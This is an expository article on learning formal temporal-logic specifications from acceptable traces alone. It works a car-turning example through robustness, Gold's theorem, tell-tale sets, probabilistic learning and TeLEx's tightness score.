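# Learning formal specifications from acceptable behaviour alone

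## Traces, specifications and the two ways a learned rule can be wrong

Specification mining infers a formal rule from recordings of a system's behaviour. The system can be a program, a car, a robot or a network of chemical reactions, and the rule is a formula or an automaton exact enough for a computer to check. Engineers need such rules because verification tools and run-time monitors require a precise statement of correct behaviour, and often nobody has written one. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes writing specifications by hand as tedious and error-prone, and the resulting shortage as a major bottleneck for formal verification.

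Most mining methods work from a mixture of good and bad recordings. The task is harder when every recording shows acceptable behaviour, because the data then fit a rule that permits everything just as well as a rule that permits only the recorded behaviour.

### Basic terms

A *trace* is a finite record of a system's behaviour over time, such as the sequence of calls a program makes to a library or a car's speed measured every two seconds. A *specification* divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it amounts to the set of acceptable traces. The set of traces that a formula or automaton accepts is its *language*, and two formulas with the same language are the same specification, even if they look different.

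A *positive example* is a trace known or assumed to be acceptable. A *negative example*, or counterexample, is a trace known to be unacceptable. In practice, people often treat a log as a positive example only because nothing visibly went wrong while the system was running.

Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, classify mining methods in several ways, two of which matter throughout. The first is whether the learner can obtain new traces. A *passive* learner works from a fixed set of traces, while an *active* learner can use the system, or a simulation of it, to produce new behaviour and test a guess. The second is how much of the rule is given in advance. In template-based mining, a person supplies a *template*, a formula with a fixed structure but blank thresholds or time bounds, and the learner fills in the numbers. In template-free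 mining, the learner must also find the structure. In both cases, the set of candidate specifications the learner can choose from is called its *concept class*.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

For measured values the usual language is signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. Its smallest formulas are thresholds such as speed ≤ 10. "And", "or" and "not" combine them, and temporal operators place them in a window of time, counted from the moment of evaluation:

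- G[a,b] φ ("always") holds if φ is true at every moment from a to b seconds ahead.
- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") holds if φ is true at one or more moments in that window.

G[0,6](speed ≤ 10) requires the car to stay at or below 10 for the next six seconds, while F[0,6](speed ≤ 10) requires it to be at or below 10 at some point in those six seconds. The operators can be nested, so F[0,6] G[0,4](speed ≤ 10) requires the car to begin a four-second stretch at or below 10 within the next six seconds. STL also has an "until" operator, from which G and F can be derived.

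A yes-or-no verdict throws away a good deal when the quantities are continuous. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that such a verdict lumps together a signal that misses a limit by a hair and one that misses it by miles, even though noise or a small error in the model could account for the near miss. The remedy is *robustness*, a number for how far a trace is from violating a formula, negative if the trace violates it. Donzé and Maler credit the idea to Fainekos and Pappas, who based it on the distance between a behaviour and the edge of the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula. In practice people compute it from the inside of the formula outwards. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

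| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ c | c − speed(t) |
| speed ≥ c | speed(t) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |

An "and" is only as secure as its weaker half. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in the window, so its worst moment determines how secure it is. "Eventually" is an "or" over those moments, so it depends on the best one.

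*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) states the two properties that make robustness useful. When robustness is nonzero, its sign shows whether the trace satisfies the formula. If a trace satisfies a formula with robustness r, so does every other trace whose values differ from it by less than r at every moment. The paper's algorithm computes robustness in time proportional to the number of samples, so a miner can try many candidate formulas on the same data.

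### A car slows for a turn

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017), in *TeLEx*, a tool that learns STL formulas from positive examples alone, use a small driving example that is worth keeping in a slightly simplified form. A car starts a turn, and a sensor samples its speed every two seconds:

| Seconds since the turn began | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The template is F[0,6](speed ≤ α), where α is the blank to fill in. Evaluated at the start of a turn, it requires the car's speed to be α or lower at some point within six seconds.

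At the four samples, the condition speed ≤ α has robustness α − 14, α − 12, α − 10 and α − 8. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, so the formula's robustness is α − 8. At α = 7 the robustness is −1 and the trace violates the formula. At α = 8 it is 0 and the trace just satisfies the formula, since 8 ≤ 8. Every larger value of α also fits the trace, with robustness 2 at α = 10 and 992 at α = 1000.

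Now suppose that the true requirement, which the learner never sees, is that a turning car must get down to 9.

If a learner picks α = 1000, its rule accepts the recorded trace, but it also accepts a car that holds a steady 14 through the bend and one that accelerates from 14 to 40. This is *overgeneralization*, where the learned rule accepts traces that the true specification forbids. A monitor built on this rule would not flag any dangerous turn.

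A learner that picks α = 8 makes the opposite mistake, *undergeneralization*, in which the learned rule rejects traces that the true specification allows. A car with speeds 14, 12, 10, 9 behaves acceptably, but its robustness under the learned rule is 8 − 9 = −1, so the monitor raises an alarm.

A learned rule with the right template and a single threshold can be too permissive or too strict, but not both. With the wrong template, it can be both at once. The formula G[0,6](speed ≤ 14) fits the recording, but it accepts a car that holds a steady 14, which the true requirement forbids, and rejects a car that enters the turn at 15 and slows to 8, which the true requirement allows. Changing the threshold of 14 would not fix both errors.

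Robustness doesn't help in choosing α because it grows with α without limit. A learner that looks for the most robust fit will therefore keep raising α, to 1000 and beyond. Jha and colleagues criticise robustness for this reason and replace it with *tightness*, a measure of how little a rule allows beyond the observed traces.

Robustness also does not capture timing, a limitation that Donzé and Maler describe and try to address with a separate measure. The recorded car reaches 8 only at the last sample in the window, but a car that reached 8 immediately and then sped up would have the same robustness, α − 8. If the recorded car had braked one sample later, with speeds 14, 14, 12, 10, its robustness would be α − 10. Under a rule with α = 9, that delay would turn a seemingly safe +1 into a violation.

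### Rules about events

For the many systems that produce discrete events instead of measurements, the counterpart of STL is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). A trace is a sequence of instants, each with a list of the propositions true at that instant. The operators "next", "until", "eventually" (F) and "always" (G) refer to the order of instants, not to clock time. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later instant in the trace. The formula G(turn → F slow) requires the system to slow down at the same instant as every turn or later. The sequence turn, cruise, slow satisfies it, but slow, turn, cruise does not. Some formulas change meaning when traces are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that "always eventually φ", which on an infinite trace means that φ recurs forever, means on a finite trace only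 that φ holds at the last instant.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can also express a specification. It has finitely many states, including one start state, and each combination of state and input symbol leads to a single next state. It reads a trace symbol by symbol and accepts if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The turning rule needs only two states, with one event per step. The machine starts in an accepting state, "nothing owed". The symbol "turn" moves it to a non-accepting state, "slowing owed", "slow" moves it back, and "cruise" leaves it where it is. DFAs can express everything LTLf can, and more. De Giacomo and Vardi's simplest example is the set of all traces of even length, which a two-state machine can recognise by switching state at each symbol but no LTLf formula can express. Choosing a specification language therefore fixes the concept class, and with it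 the available generalizations, before any data arrive.

### Two rules that fit any acceptable data

The formula "true" fits any collection of positive examples, because every trace satisfies it. So does a DFA with a single accepting state that loops back to itself on every symbol. At the other extreme, the list of observed traces also fits, and it counts as a specification because any set of traces does. Neither extreme contains information about where acceptable behaviour ends.

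There are 3⁴ = 81 possible traces of four events when each event is turn, cruise or slow. If three different traces have been recorded, any set of traces that contains those three is consistent with the data. There are 2⁷⁸ such sets, about 3 × 10²³.

Additional acceptable traces can correct a rule that is too tight, but not one that is too loose. Each new acceptable trace halves the number of consistent sets, because it eliminates all those that leave it out. No acceptable trace can eliminate "true", because "true" leaves nothing out. In the driving example, one good recording with a lowest speed of 9 rules out α = 8, but no good recording can rule out α = 1000. A single negative example, such as a steady 14 labelled "unacceptable", rules out "true" and every α from 14 upwards.

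Obvious tie-breakers lead the learner to one extreme or the other. Preferring the shortest formula selects "true", as Neider and Roy note. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) points out, for automata, that preferring the smallest language selects the list of recorded traces. A template such as F[0,6](speed ≤ α) rules out the list, because no value of α singles out the recorded trace, but α can still be set too loosely. Any method for this setting needs a further reason, from outside the traces, to choose a rule between the two extremes.

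### Origins in software and in signals

The term "specification mining" comes from software. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) wanted to find the rules that programs must follow when they call a library, because verification tools required them and programmers were reluctant to write them down. Their example is the socket interface for network connections, where a server must create a socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept each connection, read and write, and then close what it opened. Their tool instruments a program to log its calls, cuts the log into short scenarios involving related objects, and fits an automaton with a probability on each transition. It then deletes the rarely used transitions, leaving an automaton that a person can inspect.

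Nobody labels the traces in this scheme. It relies on the assumption that a program which has passed some tests mostly uses the library correctly, so common behaviour is probably correct. The example program in the paper has a bug, a path on which it returns without closing its socket, but most of its runs never take that path. A miner can learn the proper protocol from the good runs, and a verification tool can then use that protocol to find the bad path. However, deleting rare transitions removes rare legitimate behaviour as well as rare mistakes, and nothing in the traces distinguishes the two. Ammons and colleagues also acknowledged that the problem in its pure form has no solution, citing E. Mark Gold's theorem that no learner can reliably identify regular languages from positive examples alone.

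Work on signals reached the same point about a decade later. *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) starts with a trace and a formula that has blanks for thresholds and time bounds, whereas verification usually checks a trace against a complete formula. It computes the validity domain, which is the set of all values for the blanks that make the formula true of the trace. For F[0,6](speed ≤ α) and the turning car, that domain is all α ≥ 8. The exact method, which uses algebraic elimination, was slow. On a formula about how quickly a disturbed signal settles, it took 3 seconds for 8 samples and 84 seconds for 16, and exceeded a ten-minute limit at 32. An approximate search handled 1,024 samples.

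Asarin and colleagues wrote that traces that occur are available but "nobody gives us impossible traces", so it is natural to look for the strongest formulas that still fit. Often there are several. If the deadline in the turning rule is also left blank, the recording supports "at most 14 immediately", "at most 12 within two seconds", "at most 10 within four" and "at most 8 within six", and none of these implies another. They also doubted that the strongest fit is always preferable, since values well inside the validity domain satisfy the data more robustly, and thought the best answer might be to show the user the trade-off.

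### Why the violations are missing

In some fields, staging a violation is too dangerous. Roy and colleagues give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting negative traces could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Jha and colleagues add that, for a vehicle already on the road, it is hard to design a safe experiment that probes the limits, which rules out active learning as well as labelled data.

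In other cases, the reason is simply that an observer can see only what a system does. This is true of someone who can only run a black box and watch it, and of a biologist who records a cell.

In these cases, "negative example" has two meanings. Jha and colleagues use it for a trajectory that the system will never execute, while someone writing safety requirements uses it for one that the system must not execute, whether or not it could. If a car has never exceeded 8 at the end of a turn, the reason may be a rule or a slow driver. A miner that fits the recordings tightly produces a description of how the car has behaved, and turning that description into a requirement needs an argument that the recordings do not supply.

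Much of the field avoids these problems by requiring negative traces. Only two of the 12 rows in Neider and Roy's comparison of methods for linear temporal logic are for methods that learn from positive examples alone. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) defines its task as finding a formula that separates positive from negative traces. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) defines its task the same way. Its tool, GR1MINE, learns formulas that require a system to keep its guarantees as long as its environment meets certain assumptions. GR1MINE is fast and found a usable formula for all 60 benchmarks in its main test suite. Without negative traces, however, the formula "true" would satisfy the definition of the task.

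Negative traces do not guarantee that a learner finds the intended rule either. Kouteili and colleagues describe a developer who hopes to recover "whenever a happens, b eventually follows" and gets "a or not b", because that shorter formula happens to separate the positive traces in the sample from the negative ones. A negative trace excludes only the rules that accept it, so many wrong rules can still fit a sample that has only a few negative traces.

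Such traces tend to come from a specification that is already known, as their experiments show. Each benchmark supplied 20 positive and 20 negative traces, and a solver used the benchmark's true specification to construct half of the negative ones, so that they satisfied the assumptions and broke at least one guarantee. Someone who has only the logs of a working pacemaker can't do this, because they don't yet have the specification they are mining the logs to find.

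## What acceptable traces alone can and cannot determine

Given enough acceptable traces, a learner can recover some rules exactly, but no number of traces is enough to recover others. Which rules it can recover depends on the concept class. E. Mark Gold worked out what separates the two cases in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), partly to understand how children learn a language from examples.

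### Identification in the limit

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes the model. Someone picks a language from a class. The learner receives a *text*, an infinite sequence of strings from that language that includes every string in the language at least once, in any order. After each string, the learner guesses a language and gets no feedback. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, after some finite number of strings, its guess is correct and never changes. A class is identifiable if a single learner identifies every language in it from every text for that language.

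This is specification mining without violations, with "trace" in place of "string" and "specification" in place of "language". The setting helps the learner by eventually presenting every acceptable trace and imposing no deadline, so neither too little data nor a slow computer can explain a failure. But the learner must succeed on every text, including one that an opponent has arranged to mislead it.

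Learnability is a property of classes of rules, not of individual rules. Any single rule is learnable by itself, because a learner can always give that rule as its answer. For example, a learner that always answers "speed never exceeds 10" identifies that rule perfectly.

### A class that defeats every learner

Suppose a car's speed is always a whole number. The candidate rules are "speed never exceeds c" for c = 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with "no limit". Two traces with the same top speed satisfy the same candidate rules, so a text can be treated as a sequence of top speeds. Each rule then corresponds to the set of top speeds it allows, which is {0, 1, …, c} for a limit of c and all whole numbers for "no limit".

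Take any learner at all. An opponent builds a text for it in stages:

1. Show speed 0 over and over until the learner guesses "limit 0".
2. Show speed 1 over and over until the learner guesses "limit 1".
3. Carry on in the same way, repeating speed c at each stage until the learner guesses "limit c".

If at some stage c the learner never guesses "limit c", the opponent repeats c forever. The resulting sequence contains exactly the numbers 0 to c, so it is a complete text for "limit c", and the learner has failed to identify that rule.

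Otherwise the learner makes the guess at every stage. The sequence then includes every whole number, so it is a complete text for "no limit". But on this text the learner guesses limit 0, limit 1, limit 2 and so on without end, so it never settles on one guess and fails on "no limit".

A learner that also treats missing examples as evidence does no better. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children learning grammar could use missing examples in place of negative ones. If a child expects a kind of sentence and never hears it, that counts against the expectation. Similarly, a speed learner could start by guessing "no limit", switch to the highest speed seen so far after 1,000 traces without a new maximum, and switch back to "no limit" whenever a higher speed appears. This learner identifies every limit c. But when there is no limit, the opponent can show each speed a few thousand times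 before moving to the next, so the learner keeps switching and never settles on that answer. As Johnson points out in reply to Prinz, the proof covers every possible learner, whatever its biases or strategies.

### The same class without "no limit"

If "no limit" is removed, the class becomes easy to learn, because the learner can guess the highest speed seen so far. If the true limit is c, a trace with top speed c must eventually appear, and the guess is c from then on. Until then the guess is too low, so the learner may undergeneralize at first but never overgeneralizes.

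Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, note that every finite class of languages is identifiable in the limit, but show with a class of two languages that no fixed number of examples guarantees the right answer. Suppose the two candidates are a speed limit of 10 and no speed limit. A learner that guesses a limit of 10 until it sees a faster trace will eventually be right, but an opponent who chooses the order of the traces can hold the faster one back past any deadline. Finite classes matter in practice because capping the size of an automaton, as Roy and colleagues do, leaves only finitely many candidates. Gold's obstacle then disappears in principle, provided the true rule fits under the cap.

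The assumption that the text is complete is harder to satisfy. If the driver in the turning example always brakes to 8 or below, the recordings never include the permitted 9. They are then a complete text for the wrong rule, α = 8, and even a perfect learner will converge on 8. Identification in the limit recovers the requirement only if the system eventually does everything it is allowed to do.

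### What Gold's theorem states

Gold proved (Theorem I.8, reproduced by Johnson) that no learner can identify a class of languages in the limit from text if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. This is true even when the texts are limited to those a computer program could generate, so it holds for arbitrary texts too.

The theorem requires both halves of its condition, but later papers often drop one. Jha and colleagues describe it as ruling out learning from a class of regular languages with at least one infinite language. Read literally, that description is false, because the class of all speed limits is learnable once "no limit" is removed. Each speed limit in that class is an infinite language when treated as a set of full traces, since traces can be of any length.

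The difficulty comes from how the languages nest. Among the other misreadings Johnson collects, some writers attribute it to the complexity of the languages and others to the number of candidates. However, an infinite class in which no two languages share a string is trivial to learn, because the first string identifies the language. Johnson shows that the staged argument rules out learning any class that contains an endless chain of ever larger languages and the union of the whole chain. This wider version covers the speed limits, but Gold's own wording does not, because the speed-limit class lacks most finite sets of top speeds, such as {3, 7}.

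Gold's result, as stated, applies directly to the usual specification languages. A DFA or an LTLf formula can accept every trace, or exactly the traces on any finite list (an LTLf formula does this by spelling out each trace instant by instant). A miner that searches all DFAs or all LTLf formulas therefore cannot be guaranteed to find the true one from acceptable traces alone.

Johnson doubts that the theorem has much bearing on children, who need to succeed only in normal surroundings. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no calculator can compute every arithmetic truth but makes no practical difference to people who use calculators. The same argument applies to specification mining, because nobody arranges a car's logs to mislead a learner. But a method that does well on ordinary logs must be relying on some regularity in how those logs arise, and its results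 are reliable only where that regularity holds.

### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a class of languages is learnable exactly when every language L in the class has a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. For specifications, a tell-tale is a finite set of acceptable traces that rules out every strictly tighter candidate. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed.

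A single trace with top speed c is a tell-tale for "limit c", because any rule in the class that accepts it allows speeds of at least c. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of traces has some highest speed m, and "limit m" accepts the whole set while being strictly tighter than "no limit". The full class therefore fails Angluin's condition, but satisfies it once "no limit" is removed.

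A learner can use tell-tales by going down a numbered list of candidates and guessing the first one that accepts every trace so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose its guess settles on a rule G and the true rule is L. Every trace in the text satisfies G, so L is a subset of G. The tell-tale of G has appeared in the text, so L contains it. By the definition of a tell-tale, L cannot then be a proper subset of G, so the two are equal. For this to work on a computer, some procedure must list the members of each tell-tale, a requirement included in Angluin's full result.

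Tell-tales also show which recordings are useful. A single turn whose lowest speed is exactly 9 is a tell-tale for the rule F[0,6](speed ≤ 9), but a million turns that all get down to 8 are not.

Lange and colleagues report that some identifiable classes can be learned only by a learner that sometimes overgeneralizes along the way. In their example, the class contains an infinite language for each computer program and, if the program eventually halts, shortened versions of that language too. A learner that never overgeneralized would in effect have to work out which programs halt, which no algorithm can do. The example is contrived, and the problem does not arise with speed limits.

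### When there is a single tightest rule

A class of rules is *closed under intersection* if, whenever some rules belong to it, their intersection (the rule "satisfy all of them") does too. Such a class always has one tightest fit to the recorded traces, which is the intersection of all candidates that accept them. This intersection also accepts the traces, belongs to the class, and lies inside every other candidate that fits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call it the *closure* of the data and compare it to the convex hull of a set of points, which is the intersection of all convex shapes that contain those points.

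Single thresholds have this property because they nest. "Never above 12" and "never above 10" together amount to "never above 10", and the template F[0,6](speed ≤ α) behaves the same way. A range with both ends blank, such as "speed always between a and b", also has the property, because the intersection of two overlapping ranges is itself a range. The tightest fit runs from the lowest recorded speed to the highest.

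If the deadline is left blank, the template can no longer always express two of its formulas joined by "and". For example, with only one threshold and one deadline, it cannot require both "at most 10 within four seconds" and "at most 8 within six". This is why the recorded turn had several strongest formulas instead of one.

Disjunctions can also leave a class without a unique tightest rule. Suppose a machine has run at steady speeds of 10, 20 and 30, and a rule may permit one or two ranges of speeds. Both "10 to 20, or exactly 30" and "exactly 10, or 20 to 30" fit the recordings. They overlap only at the three recorded speeds, and a rule permitting just those would need three ranges. The class therefore contains two tightest rules, and only the first permits 15. Allowing any number of ranges restores a unique tightest rule, but that rule permits only the recorded speeds.

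A cap on the number of alternatives often preserves learnability in the limit, even when it leaves no unique tightest rule for a finite sample. According to Lange and colleagues, if each string belongs to only finitely many languages in a class, then for any fixed k the unions of up to k of those languages form a learnable class. Without the cap, the unions may not be learnable. For example, if a class contains the language of all strings and, for each string, the language containing only that string, then its finite unions include every finite language and one infinite one. Gold's theorem shows that such a class is not learnable.

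### What assumptions about chance recover

Gold's opponent can show the same speed a million times before moving on, which a random process would almost never do. Several classic results avoid the theorem's limits by assuming that examples arrive at random. Jha and colleagues list the main ones, which differ in what they assume about the randomness and in how much the learner can recover.

James Horning (1969) studied context-free grammars in which each production has a probability. He assumed that the examples are drawn from the unknown grammar according to those probabilities, and showed that a learner can then converge to the correct grammar with probability one. Angluin later extended the result to formal languages in general, provided each has a probability distribution. Under this assumption, missing examples do become evidence. Suppose that, if there were no limit, one trace in a hundred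 would exceed 10. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent traces would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Prinz's suggestion works here, but only because the candidate "no limit" specified how often fast driving occurs. Specifications normally define what is acceptable but not how common it is.

In Leslie Valiant's (1984) model, the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which the learner need not know. The learner only has to be *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with high probability its rule makes few errors on further draws. Valiant showed that monomials and k-CNF formulas can be learned in this sense from positive examples alone. A *monomial* is an "and" of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the car signalled and did not cross the line". A *k-CNF* formula is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most k conditions.

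Both classes are closed under intersection, and a simple learner finds the most restrictive rule in the class that accepts every example. For monomials, it starts with every possible condition and removes each one that an example violates. No example violates a condition of the true rule, so the true conditions all remain. The learned rule therefore never accepts anything the true rule forbids, though it may reject something acceptable.

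With n yes-or-no variables, (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) independent examples are enough to keep the rate of false rejections at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. There are 2n possible conditions, counting negations. If every surviving condition fails on at most ε/2n of acceptable traces, together they reject at most ε of them. A condition that fails more often survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/2n)ᵐ. Summed over all 2n conditions, this probability is at most δ when m reaches the number above. For ten variables, with ε and δ both at 5%, that number is about 2,400. For k-CNF, the learner needs more examples because it eliminates clauses, which outnumber single conditions.

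The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the examples. If a fleet collected its logs in summer, the 5% limit does not apply to false alarms in winter. The guarantee also allows the rule to reject every acceptable manoeuvre of some rare kind, provided those manoeuvres make up less than 5% of driving.

Stephen Muggleton (1996) considered logic programs in a Bayesian setting, assuming a prior probability for each program and examples drawn at random from those that the true program accepts. Under these assumptions, a learner can make its expected error as low as desired from positive examples alone. A permissive program spreads its probability over many possible examples, so it assigns less to the ones that occurred. This penalty, which some miners of temporal formulas also use, keeps the learner from favouring programs that accept almost anything. However, the expected error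 is an average over the prior, so the learner's error may still be high if the prior makes the true program very improbable.

### Producing acceptable traces without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, motivated by large language models, asked the learner to produce new strings from the language instead of identifying it. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some finite point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and has not yet appeared. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, under the same adversarial texts that make identification impossible.

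The speed limits show why this is easier. The learner can output any new trace that is no faster than the fastest one seen. Such a trace is acceptable under every limit that fits the data, and also if there is no limit, so the learner doesn't need to determine whether a limit exists.

This trick works only if the closure of the data contains an unseen string, which is not always true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a collection where each language is an evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus an arbitrary finite set of extra ones. The numbers seen so far might all be extras, so the languages that fit them have no other numbers in common. Their general algorithm handles this case by numbering the candidates. A candidate is *critical* if it fits the data and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits. At step t, the algorithm outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate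 among the first t.

To see why this works, let K be the true language, which is somewhere on the list. For each earlier candidate that does not contain all of K, the text eventually includes a string that the candidate lacks, which rules it out. Once all of these candidates are ruled out, K is critical and remains so. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of K, so its strings are valid. The algorithm cannot tell when K has become critical, or which candidate is K.

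The output may be valid and still leave out most acceptable behaviour, because the later critical candidates can be ever smaller subsets of K. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) study this trade-off between validity and breadth. Requiring breadth makes the task harder, and some versions of the requirement make it as hard as identification. A recent sequel, *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), studies learners with limited memory. In the speed-limit example, the learner needs to store only one number.

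An engineer could use generation to produce new test inputs that respect an unknown rule. Generation does not provide a monitor, because a monitor must classify any trace the system produces, including those near the boundary of acceptable behaviour.

### Detecting unacceptable behaviour

The monitor's task is closer to the one analysed in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025). In that setting, K is the set of correct statements and G is the set of statements a language model can produce. A detector receives a text for K and can ask whether any statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether G contains anything outside K. For specifications, K is the set of acceptable traces, G is the set of traces a new controller can produce, and the question is whether the controller can break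 the rule.

They proved that a countable class allows such a detector exactly when the class is identifiable in the limit. If it is identifiable, the detector can simply guess K, then check a growing list of traces for any that are in G but outside the guess.

Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify K. The learner treats each candidate rule in turn as G and uses the detector to test whether it allows traces outside K. Candidates that leave out part of K eventually conflict with the text, and the detector eventually flags those that are too permissive. The first candidate on the list to survive both tests is K.

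In the speed example, suppose the new controller can drive at any speed. The detector should output "violation" if there is any limit and "no violation" otherwise. It fails on the same kind of staged text as before. At each stage, the opponent repeats speed c until the detector outputs "violation", as it must if the limit is c, then moves to c + 1. If the detector outputs "violation" at every stage, the text covers all speeds, so there is no limit and the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

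Karbasi and colleagues also consider a detector that eventually sees every possible trace, each with a correct label. Detection is then possible for every countable class. The detector only has to report a violation once a trace labelled unacceptable turns out to be in G. For example, one trace with top speed 11, labelled unacceptable, is enough to show that the controller that can drive at any speed violates the specification.

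Gold showed that labelled positive and negative examples also let a learner identify the primitive recursive languages, a very broad class that includes everything a DFA or an LTLf formula can express. The learner can guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with every label. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that with positive examples alone, this strategy stays forever on the first candidate that contains the true language, even if that candidate also accepts unacceptable traces. Labelled examples eventually include one of those traces, which rules the candidate out.

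These results assume that every violation eventually appears with its label. That assumption is hard to meet for medical devices and cars whose violations nobody can safely record. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether noisy labels would suffice. Their proof also requires a labelled violation that the controller under test can commit. If the controller's only fault is taking wet corners too fast, a thousand labelled examples of bad lane changes will not reveal it.

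## Fitting the numbers in a signal temporal logic template tightly

A template fixes the structure of a rule, and the learner looks for thresholds and time bounds that make the rule hold for every recorded trace while allowing as little other behaviour as possible. If only one threshold is missing, the tightest value is simply the one that the recordings only just satisfy. Finding a tight fit is harder when many values are missing, because tightening one can mean loosening another.

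### Two objectives that fail

For the recorded turn, with speeds 14, 12, 10 and 8, the template F[0,6](speed ≤ α) has robustness α − 8, so maximizing robustness picks the loosest α available. If α must lie between 5 and 20, the result is 20, as it would be for a car that braked to 3. Templates with "always" have the same problem, because loosening a threshold raises the margin at every sample, including the smallest margin.

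Minimizing the absolute value of robustness is an obvious repair, but it can produce a rule that the recorded car violates. The absolute value is 0 at α = 8 and 0.01 at both 8.01, where the car satisfies the rule, and 7.99, where it does not. A numerical solver that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may return either. The slope of the absolute value also jumps from −1 to +1 at the optimum, which can cause problems for methods that rely on the slope shrinking as they get close.

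If a template has one blank threshold, a tight value can be calculated directly, without a search. For F[0,6](speed ≤ α), the boundary between satisfaction and violation is the lowest speed in the window, and a calculation much like the one for robustness can return it. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026) does this by changing the values that the basic predicates contribute, so that the result is a parameter on the boundary. With several blanks, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and someone has to choose a point on it.

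### The set of all valid settings

Asarin and colleagues avoided the choice by computing the whole validity domain. For several traces, this is the overlap of their individual domains. Their approximate search relies on *polarity*. A blank has positive polarity if raising it can only make the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if raising it can only make the formula harder to satisfy.

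In F[0,T](speed ≤ α), with the deadline T also blank, both blanks have positive polarity. The recorded car satisfies the formula at T = 4 and α = 11, so it also satisfies it whenever T ≥ 4 and α ≥ 11. It violates the formula at T = 3 and α = 9, so it also violates it whenever T ≤ 3 and α ≤ 9. Each check therefore determines the result for a whole rectangle of values. The search keeps checking points in the undecided gap between the two regions, like a binary search in several dimensions, until the gap is as narrow as the user wants.

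Each check is quick, but the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of blanks. *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL* describes a different algorithm, which works up from the formula's parts and tracks how the valid set changes over time. The polarity argument also doesn't cover every template. In Bartocci and colleagues' example, "f(x) > p and g(x) < p", raising p makes one half harder to satisfy and the other half easier.

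All these methods return a set of settings, and the engineer still has to pick one. TeLEx returns a single setting.

### What ε-tight means

TeLEx takes a set of traces and a template without negations, in which each blank may have a permitted range. Jha and colleagues define the target as follows. A setting of the blanks is *ε-tight* if

- every recorded trace satisfies the resulting formula, and
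- moving the blanks by at most ε each can produce a formula that at least one recorded trace violates.

For the single recorded turn, α = 8 is ε-tight for every positive ε, because any smaller value makes the formula false. The value 8.24 is ε-tight for any ε above 0.24.

The definition is weaker than it looks because it requires only one blank to be near its limit. Take the template "speed always between a and b". The setting a = −1000 and b = 14 is ε-tight for every positive ε, since lowering b slightly excludes the recorded speed of 14, even though the lower bound is too loose to be useful. A learner could leave 23 of 24 blanks this loose and still meet the definition. Whether TeLEx does better depends on the score it maximizes.

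### A score that peaks at the boundary

The ideal score for α in the turning example would be negative below 8, infinite at 8 and zero above it. No slope-based solver could climb such a function, so Jha and colleagues use a smooth approximation. Where a threshold condition holds with margin r, its score is

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β is a number of at least 1 that the user chooses. When r is positive, the denominator r + e^(−βr) is less than 1 + r, which is less than e^r, so the first term exceeds the second and P is positive. When r is negative, the inequality reverses and P is negative. At r = 0 both terms equal 1. P therefore has the same sign as robustness, but it falls back towards zero as the margin grows.

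With β = 10, the recorded turn gives these scores, where r is the margin at the last sample, α − 8:

| α | r | P(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −2.72 |
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.1 | 0.1 | 1.23 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1000 | 992 | 0.001 |

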